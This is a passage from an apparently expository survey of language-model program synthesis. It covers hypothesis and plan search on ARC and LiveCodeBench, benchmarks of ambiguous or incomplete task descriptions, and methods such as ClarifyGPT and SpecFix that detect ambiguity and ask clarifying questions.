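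Neither study tested what a description adds. HYSYNTH's prompts contained examples and a grammar, and Li, Parsert and Polgreen replaced meaningful function names with generic ones so that GPT-3.5 couldn't guess the task from the names. A description could help such hybrids by improving the model's guesses, but the gains above come from searching for programs close to guesses the models made without one.

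Researchers still build hybrids of this kind with newer models. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (2025) combines four search strategies that together solve about 30% of the tasks a model still fails after trying to correct its own programs. *Distance-Guided Search in Program Synthesis with Imperfect LLM Solutions* uses the overall structure of a model's wrong program and first tries candidates that closely resemble it.

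### Writing hypotheses before programs

A language model can also search in words before it writes any code. In the standard version of *Hypothesis Search*, nobody supplies a description. GPT-4 sees only the examples for a puzzle and writes descriptions of its own. On ARC, the system by Wang, Zelikman and colleagues works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 64 hypotheses in English about the rule behind the examples.
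2. GPT-4 condenses them into eight. In another version, a person picks out a correct one.
3. GPT-4 writes eight Python programs for each remaining hypothesis.
4. The system runs the programs on the examples and accepts one that passes them all.
5. If none passes, GPT-4 sees each program's error message or wrong output and revises it, up to three times. If there is still no success, the system uses the program that passed the most examples.

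The second step is meant to save money. Testing one hypothesis could cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could cost $96 for a single puzzle. The 64 hypotheses included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. When a person picked out the correct hypothesis, GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 33 of those 49. Summarizing the hypotheses was less reliable, because the summaries were sometimes vague or left out the correct idea.

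To measure what the hypotheses contributed, the researchers also had GPT-4 write programs directly from the examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Answer directly | Programs only | Hypotheses, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (100 puzzles) | 17 | 23 | 24 before revisions, 30 after |
| ARC-style puzzles with one row (108) | 39.6 | 61.1 | 73.1 |
| Changing lists of numbers (100) | 31 | 59 | 69 |
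| Spreadsheet-style string tasks (89) | – | 94.3 | 94.3 |

Most of the ARC gain usually credited to hypotheses, from 23% to 30% accuracy, may have come from testing and revising programs. The version with hypotheses reached 30% after up to three rounds of revisions, and the account of the programs-only version mentions none. Before any revisions, the version with hypotheses solved 24 puzzles, only one more than the programs-only version.

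The results for one-row puzzles and lists are more convincing. The programs-only version wrote 80 programs per one-row puzzle, compared with 64 for the version with hypotheses, and its accuracy was still 12 points lower. On lists, both versions wrote 64 programs. A correct hypothesis about a list almost always led to a correct program, so each new hypothesis gave GPT-4 another chance to solve the task. On ARC, GPT-4 often failed to produce a correct hypothesis, and often couldn't implement the correct ones it did produce. The string tasks were easy enough for GPT-4 to program directly.

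A further experiment used Parsel, a method that splits a solution into parts, has a model write several versions of each part and tests the combinations. Three parts with four versions each give 64 programs from only 12 pieces of code. Parsel raised the success rate from 45% to 47.5% with human-written descriptions but lowered it with GPT-4's own hypotheses, which shows that the results depend on the quality of the hypothesis.

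### PlanSearch: varied plans for varied programs

Sampling more programs doesn't help much if a model keeps producing versions of the same wrong idea. Wang, Cassano and colleagues found that repeated samples often differ only in minor details. Training a model to follow instructions may contribute to this. For many open models, the instruction-trained version does much better than the base model when each generates one program, but the advantage disappears or even reverses when each generates many.

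One experiment tested whether the idea or the code mattered more. For each of 75 contest problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only some of the time, the model wrote five plans in English and 25 programs for each plan. The success rates for individual plans moved towards 0% and 100%, so many plans nearly always led to correct code or nearly always to wrong code. If the plan made little difference, all five would have led to similar success rates. In another test, GPT-4o-mini did significantly better after receiving a description of a correct solution, even one only ten tokens long.

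PlanSearch deliberately varies the plans a model writes before coding. The model first writes several observations about the problem, such as "use binary search". PlanSearch forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one, and asks the model for new observations based on each. It then combines the new observations in the same way. If the model writes four observations each time, the first stage produces 11 combinations and each of those leads to 11 more, giving 121 at the second stage. The model turns each of these into a plan. PlanSearch then tells the model that the plan is wrong and asks for another, which doubles the number of plans to 242. Finally, the model converts each plan into pseudocode and then into Python. Many of the observations are wrong, but they are meant to lead the model to ideas it would otherwise rarely try.

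A simpler method, IdeaSearch, has the model write one plan before each program. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that each method solved. The test used only problems from May to September 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

| Model | One sample | 200 samples | IdeaSearch, 200 programs | PlanSearch, 200 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
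| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

Writing a plan first accounts for 14.6 of the 21.4 points that PlanSearch gained over ordinary sampling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are pass@200 scores, which count a problem as solved if any of 200 sampled programs is correct, so matching them in practice would require a way to pick out the right program.

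The researchers also measured how varied the ideas were. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of programs for the same problem and judged whether they used the same idea. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (pairs with the same idea ÷ all pairs)

Forty programs make 780 pairs, so if 312 of those pairs share an idea, D is 0.6, the fraction that don't. Across models and methods, higher diversity was associated with a larger relative improvement from one sample to 200. This is only a correlation, and it relies on a language model's judgement, but it is consistent with the five-plan experiment.

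Varying the ideas can make a single program less likely to be correct, which matters when the user wants only one. Suppose a model uses one idea in 90% of its samples and each of 20 others in 0.5%, and that the right idea always leads to correct code. If one of the 20 is right, 100 samples have a 39% chance of including it. Spreading the samples evenly over all 21 ideas raises this to 99%. But if the most common idea is right, spreading them evenly lowers the success rate for a single sample (pass@1) from 90% to about 5%. PlanSearch lowered pass@1 for several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

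### Evolving instructions or evolving code on ARC

By 2025, many ARC solvers were proposing, testing and revising in a longer loop. Some revise English instructions, as Berman's does, and others revise code. The table shows results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles released in March 2025. The scores up to February 2026, except Berman's, come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

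| Date | System | What the outer loop revised | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Berman's solver | English instructions | 29.4% | about $30 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's solver, with Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No outer loop | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | No outer loop | 84.6% | $13.62 per puzzle |

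Poetiq's programs scored much higher than Berman's instructions at the same cost, but this doesn't show that code is the better choice, because Berman used an older model, Grok 4, and the choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Berman's solver without any outer loop, at less than a tenth of the cost. A few months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think beat both Poetiq's and Berman's systems at less than half their cost.

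These scores are no longer the highest. The ARC Prize contest, which limits computing power and bars internet access, announced its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that four teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that still searches over programs. Its agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four GPUs for 12 hours. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the score how much the programs contributed.

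Search without a language model costs far less but still solves far fewer puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used hand-written pattern detectors to guide an evolutionary search over symbolic programs. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

The choice between English and code matters less for agents that can use both. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of interactive games with no stated rules or goals. Frieder's agents test their ideas with short sequences of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

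### Do the words help, or is it extra computation?

Writing plans takes computation, so a method that plans may perform better only because it uses more computation. This could explain much of the ARC result in *Hypothesis Search*, where the advantage before revisions was one puzzle. It explains PlanSearch's results less well, because Wang, Cassano and colleagues repeated their comparison with equal amounts of computation instead of equal numbers of programs, and PlanSearch still performed better once that amount was large enough. When the amount is small, planning uses up too much of it.

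Stronger evidence suggests that newer models already do this kind of search in their own reasoning. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and PlanSearch raised its score only from 90.8% to 91.3%. The gain was small partly because the score was already high, but PlanSearch also solved only about 5% of the problems that 200 ordinary samples from o1-mini had left unsolved. The corresponding figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 48%. Deep Think's results on ARC-AGI-2 also support this, since it had no outer loop and did better than systems that revised written rules or programs from outside the model.

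Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what they can remember between moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this set-up in September 2026, at a total cost of $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. Short written notes seem to leave out much of what the model has worked out.

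Software outside the model can still help a great deal. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. That result is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from written hypotheses. For short, self-contained programming problems, the o1-mini result suggests that a separate planning stage adds little to a model that already reasons at length. Written rules and scripts are more clearly useful in long tasks, where an agent would otherwise lose what it had learned whenever its context filled up.

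## What happens when a description fits several different programs?

Sometimes several different programs match the same description. Suppose a user wants a list of numbers "filtered by" a threshold of 5. One program might keep the numbers above 5, and another might remove them. Given 3 and 8, the first program returns 8 and the second returns 3.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a formal test for this. Call each plausible interpretation of a description a reading, and let F_A(x) be the output that reading A requires for the input x. The description is ambiguous for code only if it has two plausible readings, A and B, such that

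F_A(x) ≠ F_B(x) for at least one input x

A description that doesn't specify whether to use a loop or a built-in function is not ambiguous in this sense, because both programs return the same results.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of ambiguity. Ambiguity is lexical when a word has several meanings, syntactic when the grammar allows several structures, and semantic when a whole phrase can mean different things. The fourth type, vagueness, comes from a missing detail. The descriptions in the table are from their benchmark, Orchid, with some inputs simplified.

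| Type | Description | Two readings | Input | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | Literal text, or a regular expression | "aa" and "b", pattern "a+" | nothing, or "aa" |
| Syntactic | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | "It" is the sorted list, or the original one | 8, 1, 8 | 1, 8 or 8, 1 |
| Semantic | Remove "duplicate occurrences" | Drop every repeated number, or keep its first occurrence | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3 or 1, 2, 3 |
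| Vagueness | "Return the product of the digits" | Odd digits only, or all digits | 3526 | 15 or 180 |

A poorly chosen test input can easily hide an ambiguity. Yang and colleagues illustrate the sorting task with the list 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, but in standard Python their two programs both return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for it because of how Python stores small whole numbers in a set. Given 8 and 1, the programs return different results.

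### The ceiling on a single try

Even a synthesizer that never makes a programming mistake can't always satisfy the writer of an ambiguous description. Let p_r be the probability that someone who wrote this description meant reading r, and let q_r be the probability that the synthesizer returns a program for that reading. If the synthesizer knows nothing about the user except the description, then

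P(success) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ the largest p_r

The success rate is a weighted average of the shares of users who mean each reading, so it can't be higher than the largest share. If 70% of users mean one reading and 30% mean another, the best strategy is to always choose the first, which succeeds 70% of the time. Choosing each reading as often as users mean it succeeds only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time.

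A more capable model can get closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely, makes a related point by modeling programming by description as an information-theoretic chain from the output the user imagines, to a task, to a description, to the generated output. Each step depends only on the one before, so the generated output can't carry more information about what the user wants than the description does. Raising the ceiling requires another source of information, such as an example, an earlier conversation or the answer to a question.

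Pass@k has a higher ceiling, because a synthesizer that may return two programs can cover both readings. Someone still has to choose between them.

### Orchid: four altered versions of every task

Orchid contains 1,304 Python tasks from two existing benchmarks: 164 from HumanEval, the short exercises first used to test Codex, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks make more use of programming libraries. Each task has four altered descriptions, one for each type of ambiguity, for 5,216 in total.

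The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the altered descriptions. It then checked that each one sounded natural, had the intended type of ambiguity and could lead to different programs, and retried up to five times when one failed. It also wrote out the possible readings. Experts checked 1,312 of the descriptions, which took over 246 hours, and required the original behaviour to remain a plausible reading. Nobody checked the other 3,904 individually.

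Yang and colleagues tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025. Each model wrote five programs per description, and a program counted as correct if it passed the original tests. Ambiguity lowered pass@1 by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

GPT-4 accounts for about half of that average. It lost 27 to 32 points on BigCodeBench for every type of ambiguity, including those where the other models barely changed. Because its drop hardly depended on the wording, it may have another cause, such as a fault in how those runs were set up. The table therefore separates GPT-4 from the other five models, which lost 4.2 points on average.

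| Type | Five models, HumanEval | Five models, BigCodeBench (checked) | Five models, BigCodeBench (unchecked) | GPT-4, BigCodeBench (checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | −5.0 | −4.9 | −1.8 | −29.1 |
| Syntactic | −8.3 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −28.7 |
| Semantic | −3.8 | −5.9 | −6.3 | −30.1 |
| Vagueness | −8.2 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −29.3 |

No type is consistently the worst. The large syntactic drop on HumanEval comes mostly from Claude 3.5, which lost 31 points, while the other four models lost fewer than three on average. The drop from vagueness on HumanEval is better supported, since four of the five models lost between 7 and 12 points.

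A model's five programs also conflicted more often when the description was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues counted two programs as conflicting if one passed a test that the other failed. On HumanEval, ambiguity raised the share of conflicting pairs from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Even then, most pairs did not conflict, and a model often follows the same interpretation each time. Bugs cause conflicts too, so a conflict is not a reliable sign of ambiguity. On BigCodeBench, programs from different models conflicted in 51% of pairs when the description was clear and in 57% when it was ambiguous.

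In the last experiment, five of the models had to judge whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, explain why. They usually judged it ambiguous, even when it was one of the clear originals. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous descriptions of each type, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. Half of all the descriptions were ambiguous, so flagging every one would have done equally well.

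Finding the unclear words was harder, as Claude 3.5's answers on the checked BigCodeBench tasks show:

| Claude 3.5's answer | Syntactic ambiguity | Semantic ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice it | 1.8% | 0% |
| Noticed, but didn't find the source | 73.2% | 32.9% |
| Found the source only | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| Offered plausible readings or a way to clarify | 17.1% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 graded these answers. Its grades matched human judgement on 96% of a sample of 50.

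### Incomplete and contradictory descriptions

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found much larger drops. The researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite the task descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python exercises. Each task got three new descriptions, one that was ambiguous, one that left out a requirement, and one with conflicting requirements. Five reviewers judged 85% of the rewrites natural and 93% to have the intended flaw, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand.

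All seven models in that study are old. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, later ran newer models on 378 of the altered MBPP tasks, with more extensive tests. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
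| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP with more tests | 79.7 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 12.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at the original tasks, but its score still fell 36 points when descriptions were ambiguous and 41 points when requirements were missing. Sampling 25 programs instead of one raised its score on ambiguous tasks only from 44.0% to 52.1%.

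Most of the wrong programs ran without crashing. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, the share that ran but gave a wrong result rose from 24% for the original descriptions to 54% for incomplete descriptions, 65% for ambiguous ones and 89% for contradictory ones. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description omitted "triangular", the model wrote a function that took the base area as an input. When the description called the prism a three-sided form "stretched across a distance", the model calculated the area of a triangle and ignored the length.

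Type errors accounted for 2,573 of the 3,114 errors recorded in programs that crashed. Incomplete descriptions caused 37% of them and the original descriptions 22%, perhaps because a missing detail can leave the expected type of input unclear.

### Obeying the text and failing the test

A model's score can drop on these benchmarks even when it understood the description. The digits task in Orchid was originally to return the product of the odd digits. Without the word "odd", the obvious program multiplies all the digits. That program matches the description but fails because the tests are still those of the original task.

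Suppose 99 of every 100 people who write "the product of the digits" mean all the digits. A synthesizer that always chooses this reading satisfies 99% of users, which is close to the best possible. But the benchmark accepts only the reading meant by the hundredth person, so the same synthesizer scores zero. The benchmark measures q for the original reading, no matter how rarely people who write the altered description would mean it.

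The altered MBPP tasks have the same problem. Removing the words "at one bit position only" from one description left a request to check whether two numbers differ. The obvious program for that request fails the tests. A contradictory version of another description contains instructions to find the first duplicate in a list and then to return the last one. No program can do both, and a model can pass only by ignoring the added instruction. The very low scores on contradictory descriptions are therefore weak evidence of the models' programming ability.

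Some of the "ambiguous" rewrites in the same study have only one sensible reading. One turned a request to swap capital and small letters into an instruction that letters that "normally stand tall" should now "crouch". A model that gets this task wrong may simply have failed to decode a strange paraphrase. Several of the altered HumanEval tasks also lost their input-output examples, so the wording did not cause all of the drop in performance.

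Like SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE is an ordinary benchmark with unstated requirements. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, found them in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and looked closely at two of these. Every program it examined had passed the official tests but failed a new test based on the reference solution, and the new test did not reveal an actual defect in either task.

*LHAW* (2026) is better controlled because it removes information only from tasks that its reference models could at least partly complete with the full description. This excludes tasks that were too hard, but someone still has to judge whether a sensible reader could recover what was removed.

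### Ambiguous information and missing information

If a description is ambiguous, the intended reading is at least among those the text suggests, so a good guess is possible. If the description leaves out information, a guess has to rely on convention, which is sometimes enough, as when a request for a flight to Chicago omits the departure city. Convention doesn't help when "the product of the digits" is meant to cover only the odd digits, because nothing in the phrase suggests that restriction.

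*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares ambiguous information with missing information. It uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do are either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the agent was told to produce a suitable summary of the file when the goal was ambiguous, and was told which file to use but not what result to produce when the goal was missing. Five 2026 models, each running in four agent programs, made 20,160 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed every constraint in the complete version.

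| Unclear part | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

With complete information, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information in every row, but ambiguity also lowered it a lot, so agents often fail even when they can guess what was meant. Some of the failures with unclear goals happened because agents sensibly stopped to ask a question and nobody answered.

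The zero for missing constraints is another form of the digits problem. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, slightly more than with complete information, but every finished attempt broke a rule that the agent had not been given. An agent that reads a file without knowing it is off limits has not misunderstood its instructions, but the result may be as bad for the user as if it had.

### When a vaguer description works better

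Leaving something out of a description can also help. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They altered each description by removing one constraint, using vaguer words or adding typos. Removing a constraint still lowered the average score by 11.8 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer words lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest models in the study, each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when a constraint was missing.

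One reason for the difference is repetition. A HumanEval task is a short description, whereas a contest problem also has limits, an input and output specification, and several worked examples, so a detail missing from one part may still appear in another. Richter and Papadakis also saw much smaller drops for Claude Sonnet 4.5, of 5.0 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench, on incomplete versions of tasks that included examples.

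The small average change on LiveCodeBench also hides gains and losses on individual problems. When a constraint was removed from the description, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems it had previously solved and solved 54 it had previously failed. Akli and colleagues examined the 54 improvements. They concluded that in 39% of them, the constraint had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and in another 35%, to use the wrong algorithm.

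In one such problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. When the description included a limit on road lengths, the model subtracted the longest single road instead. On the sample network, the roads total 9, the longest path is 7 and the longest road is 4, so the model answered 14 instead of 11. Without the limit, it used the right formula. In another problem, replacing "currency" with "resource" made a model process a chain of exchanges in the right direction.

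These explanations are plausible, but the evidence that the wording caused the improvements is weak. Each model wrote only one program per description, and any small change to a description can turn a failure into a success by chance. Akli and colleagues tried to guard against this by looking for problems that improved in at least two models. They found 69 when the wording was made vaguer and 27 when a constraint was removed, and in 47 of these cases no model got worse. But if each model's improvements had been spread randomly across the problems, about 58 and 31 would have improved in at least two models. The researchers call the study exploratory. Its firmer result is that removing a detail from a rich description does much less harm than removing one from a short description.

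### Dijkstra's objection

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued that programming in ordinary language was a mistake. He granted that the machine would do more of the work but doubted that people would do less, because communicating across an interface is itself work and a badly chosen interface can add work on both sides. He considered formal notation a privilege because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense. Ordinary language feels natural, he argued, because we can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

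The experiments above support part of this. A contradictory description looks like any other, and a model will usually turn it into a program that runs. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), a study of programming interfaces, also found the extra work that Dijkstra predicted. Users may have to learn which wordings give good results, even if they no longer need to learn a programming language. One participant described this as learning to play by the model's rules.

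The main reply is that users seldom have a complete specification to translate. Someone who wants the years from a column of notes may not have thought about reprints. Writing in a formal language would force them to decide, but it wouldn't show them which decision they would be happy with. Dijkstra recognised this limit in *In reply to comments*, where he wrote that the choice of a specification "may be far from obvious". He also treated it as a separate question whether a system that meets the specification is the one we want.

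Syme (2025), in *On Natural Language Programming*, argues that well-written ordinary language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. Brooker (2025) accepts Dijkstra's points about precision and the power of formal tools, but argues that most programs don't need a precise specification. For those programs, any of several readings may be acceptable, so the best possible success rate on a single try is high. That rate is low when the readings differ in a way the user cares about, and someone then has to make the choice that a formal language would have required at the start.

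## Can a synthesizer notice an unclear description and ask the right question?

Ambiguity limits a synthesizer's success rate, and asking the user a question can raise that limit. But needless questions waste the user's time, so the synthesizer first needs a way to tell which descriptions are unclear.

A common test for an unclear description is whether the programs a model writes from it give different outputs. The synthesizer samples several programs from the same description, runs them on the same inputs and groups those whose outputs match. If there is only one group, it returns a program from that group. If there are several, it asks the user about the difference between them.

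### ClarifyGPT: questions from disagreement

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this test into a four-step method:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs, including unusual ones. Simple rules then produce many variants, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs, and ClarifyGPT runs them on these inputs. If the outputs are identical, it returns one of the programs without asking anything.
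3. Otherwise, the model sees one program from each group, analyses how they differ and writes questions about the differences.
4. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

Given the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request, asked five questions, including which programming language the user preferred, although the request included a Python function header.

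Mu and colleagues recruited ten people to answer ClarifyGPT's questions about the beginner exercises in MBPP. ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 exercises as unclear and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. GPT-4's success rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, and from 51.5% to 60.2% on a much larger set of tests. However, the participants had seen test cases with the expected outputs, because they needed to know what the imaginary user wanted. Their answers may have included details that a real user would not have thought to mention.

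ClarifyGPT also depended heavily on the worked examples in its prompts. In a larger experiment on four benchmarks, with a language model simulating the user, it raised GPT-4's average from 68.0% to 75.8% when each prompt contained three examples. Without them, the average was 68.6%.

### SpecFix: rewriting the description

SpecFix, the system that Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, tries to resolve ambiguity without involving the user. It samples 20 programs and groups them by behaviour, as ClarifyGPT does. It then measures how divided they are by their semantic entropy:

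H = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

where each *s* is the share of programs in one group. H is zero if all the programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more groups. SpecFix also measures how well the programs fit any input-output examples in the description.

If any groups pass all the examples, SpecFix selects the largest of them. Otherwise, the model takes a program from the largest group overall and tries to correct it using the examples. The model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the description that should favour the selected behaviour. SpecFix samples new programs to check whether the change helped, and makes up to three attempts.

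One description called for deleting "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. An example in the description supported the first reading, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question, because the programs all behaved the same way. SpecFix used the example to correct a program, then added this sentence to the description: "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." DeepSeek-V3 then got the task right every time.

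Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions. The average success rate on those tasks rose from 46% to 61%, which raised the rate over all tasks by 3.6 points. Simply telling a model to find and resolve ambiguities lowered the success rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Prompted this way, GPT-4o rewrote 83% of the MBPP descriptions.

Most of SpecFix's benefit comes from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, the success rate rose by a relative 0.9% when SpecFix optimized only for agreement between programs, 4.2% when it optimized only for consistency with the examples, and 6.8% when it did both. This is expected because making the programs agree adds no information about what the user wants. If a description has no examples, SpecFix can only reword it to favour the model's most common reading, which may be wrong.

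### When every program makes the same mistake

Richter and Papadakis found that models often show semantic collapse, in which every sample behaves the same way even though the description has several readings. An unclear description therefore doesn't always produce disagreement between samples. Collapse is harmless if the user wanted that behaviour, but otherwise the synthesizer returns a wrong program and has no signal that it should ask a question.

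One MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. If the list contains 3, 4.5 and "dog", the answer could be 4.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number in every trial, but the tests required the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks, normally sampling ten programs per task. They called a collapse harmful if all ten programs behaved alike and none passed the tests. The table shows how often this happened with GPT-4.1-mini.

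| Benchmark | Original descriptions | Deliberately flawed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 tasks) | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| MBPP (378 tasks) | 11.1% | 23.0% ambiguous, 32.3% incomplete, 49.7% contradictory |
| LiveCodeBench (182 tasks) | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The other models had the same problem. Depending on the model, harmful collapse affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23% to 55% of the flawed versions. The largest increase was 5.5-fold.

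The high rate on LiveCodeBench probably has little to do with unclear wording, because removing details from the descriptions did not raise it. Its contest problems are hard, and a model can make the same programming mistake every time. The increases on HumanEval and MBPP are better evidence about the effect of unclear descriptions, though some of the collapsed programs there may follow a description that no longer matches its tests.

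Although the synthesizer can't rely on agreement between programs to show that a description is clear, disagreement is still a useful sign of a flaw. On average, programs written from flawed descriptions were 2.8 times as inconsistent as programs written from the originals.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini as the synthesizer and a language model given the intended behaviour as the user. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the conversations raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, far below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23.0% of the tasks, the synthesizer returned a wrong program without asking anything. In another 25.7%, it asked at least one question and still returned a wrong program. These failures occur partly because the synthesizer bases its questions on differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ only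 in how they treat an empty list, it asks about empty lists and misses the more important mistake they share.

Conversations worked much better on the flawed HumanEval tasks, whose descriptions contain examples. The success rate there rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% for the original tasks.

### What 59 identical programs can prove

Drawing more samples makes it easier to find a rare second reading. Suppose that at most a share 1 − ε of a model's programs behave in one particular way. The probability that *k* independent samples all behave that way is then at most (1 − ε)^k. To bring this probability down to δ, the synthesizer needs

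k = ⌈log δ ÷ log(1 − ε)⌉

samples, where the brackets mean "round up". With ε and δ both set to 0.05, that is 59 samples. If all 59 behave alike, the synthesizer can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the model's programs would behave differently. Ten identical samples support a much weaker conclusion, since up to 26% could still behave differently.

Lowering ε to 0.01 takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task.

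The bound describes only the model's behavior, so identical programs, however many there are, don't show that the model has understood the user correctly. Suppose a model interprets "maximum value" as the largest number 99.9% of the time, while half of users want the largest whole number. The model has a 94% chance of producing 59 identical programs, and those programs will be wrong for half of users.

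### Which question is worth asking?

Suppose a description has three readings, and 60% of users mean A, 30% mean B and 10% mean C. A synthesizer that doesn't ask does best by choosing A, which succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows what one yes/no question adds if the user answers correctly.

| Question | After "yes" | After "no" | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean A?" | Choose A, always right | Choose B, right 75% of the time | 90% |
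| "Do you mean B?" | Choose B, always right | Choose A, right 86% of the time | 90% |
| "Do you mean C?" | Choose C, always right | Choose A, right 67% of the time | 70% |

The overall success rate is the sum of the largest probability left after "yes" and the largest left after "no". Asking about A gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Asking about B is equally good if the synthesizer can ask only once. If it can ask again, asking about A first is better, because only 40% of users will need a second question, compared with 70% after the question about B.

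A question is worth asking if its expected benefit outweighs the interruption to the user. If getting the right program the first time saves the user 20 minutes, the question about A saves six minutes on average and the question about C saves only two. A question that takes three minutes to deal with is therefore worth asking for A but not for C.

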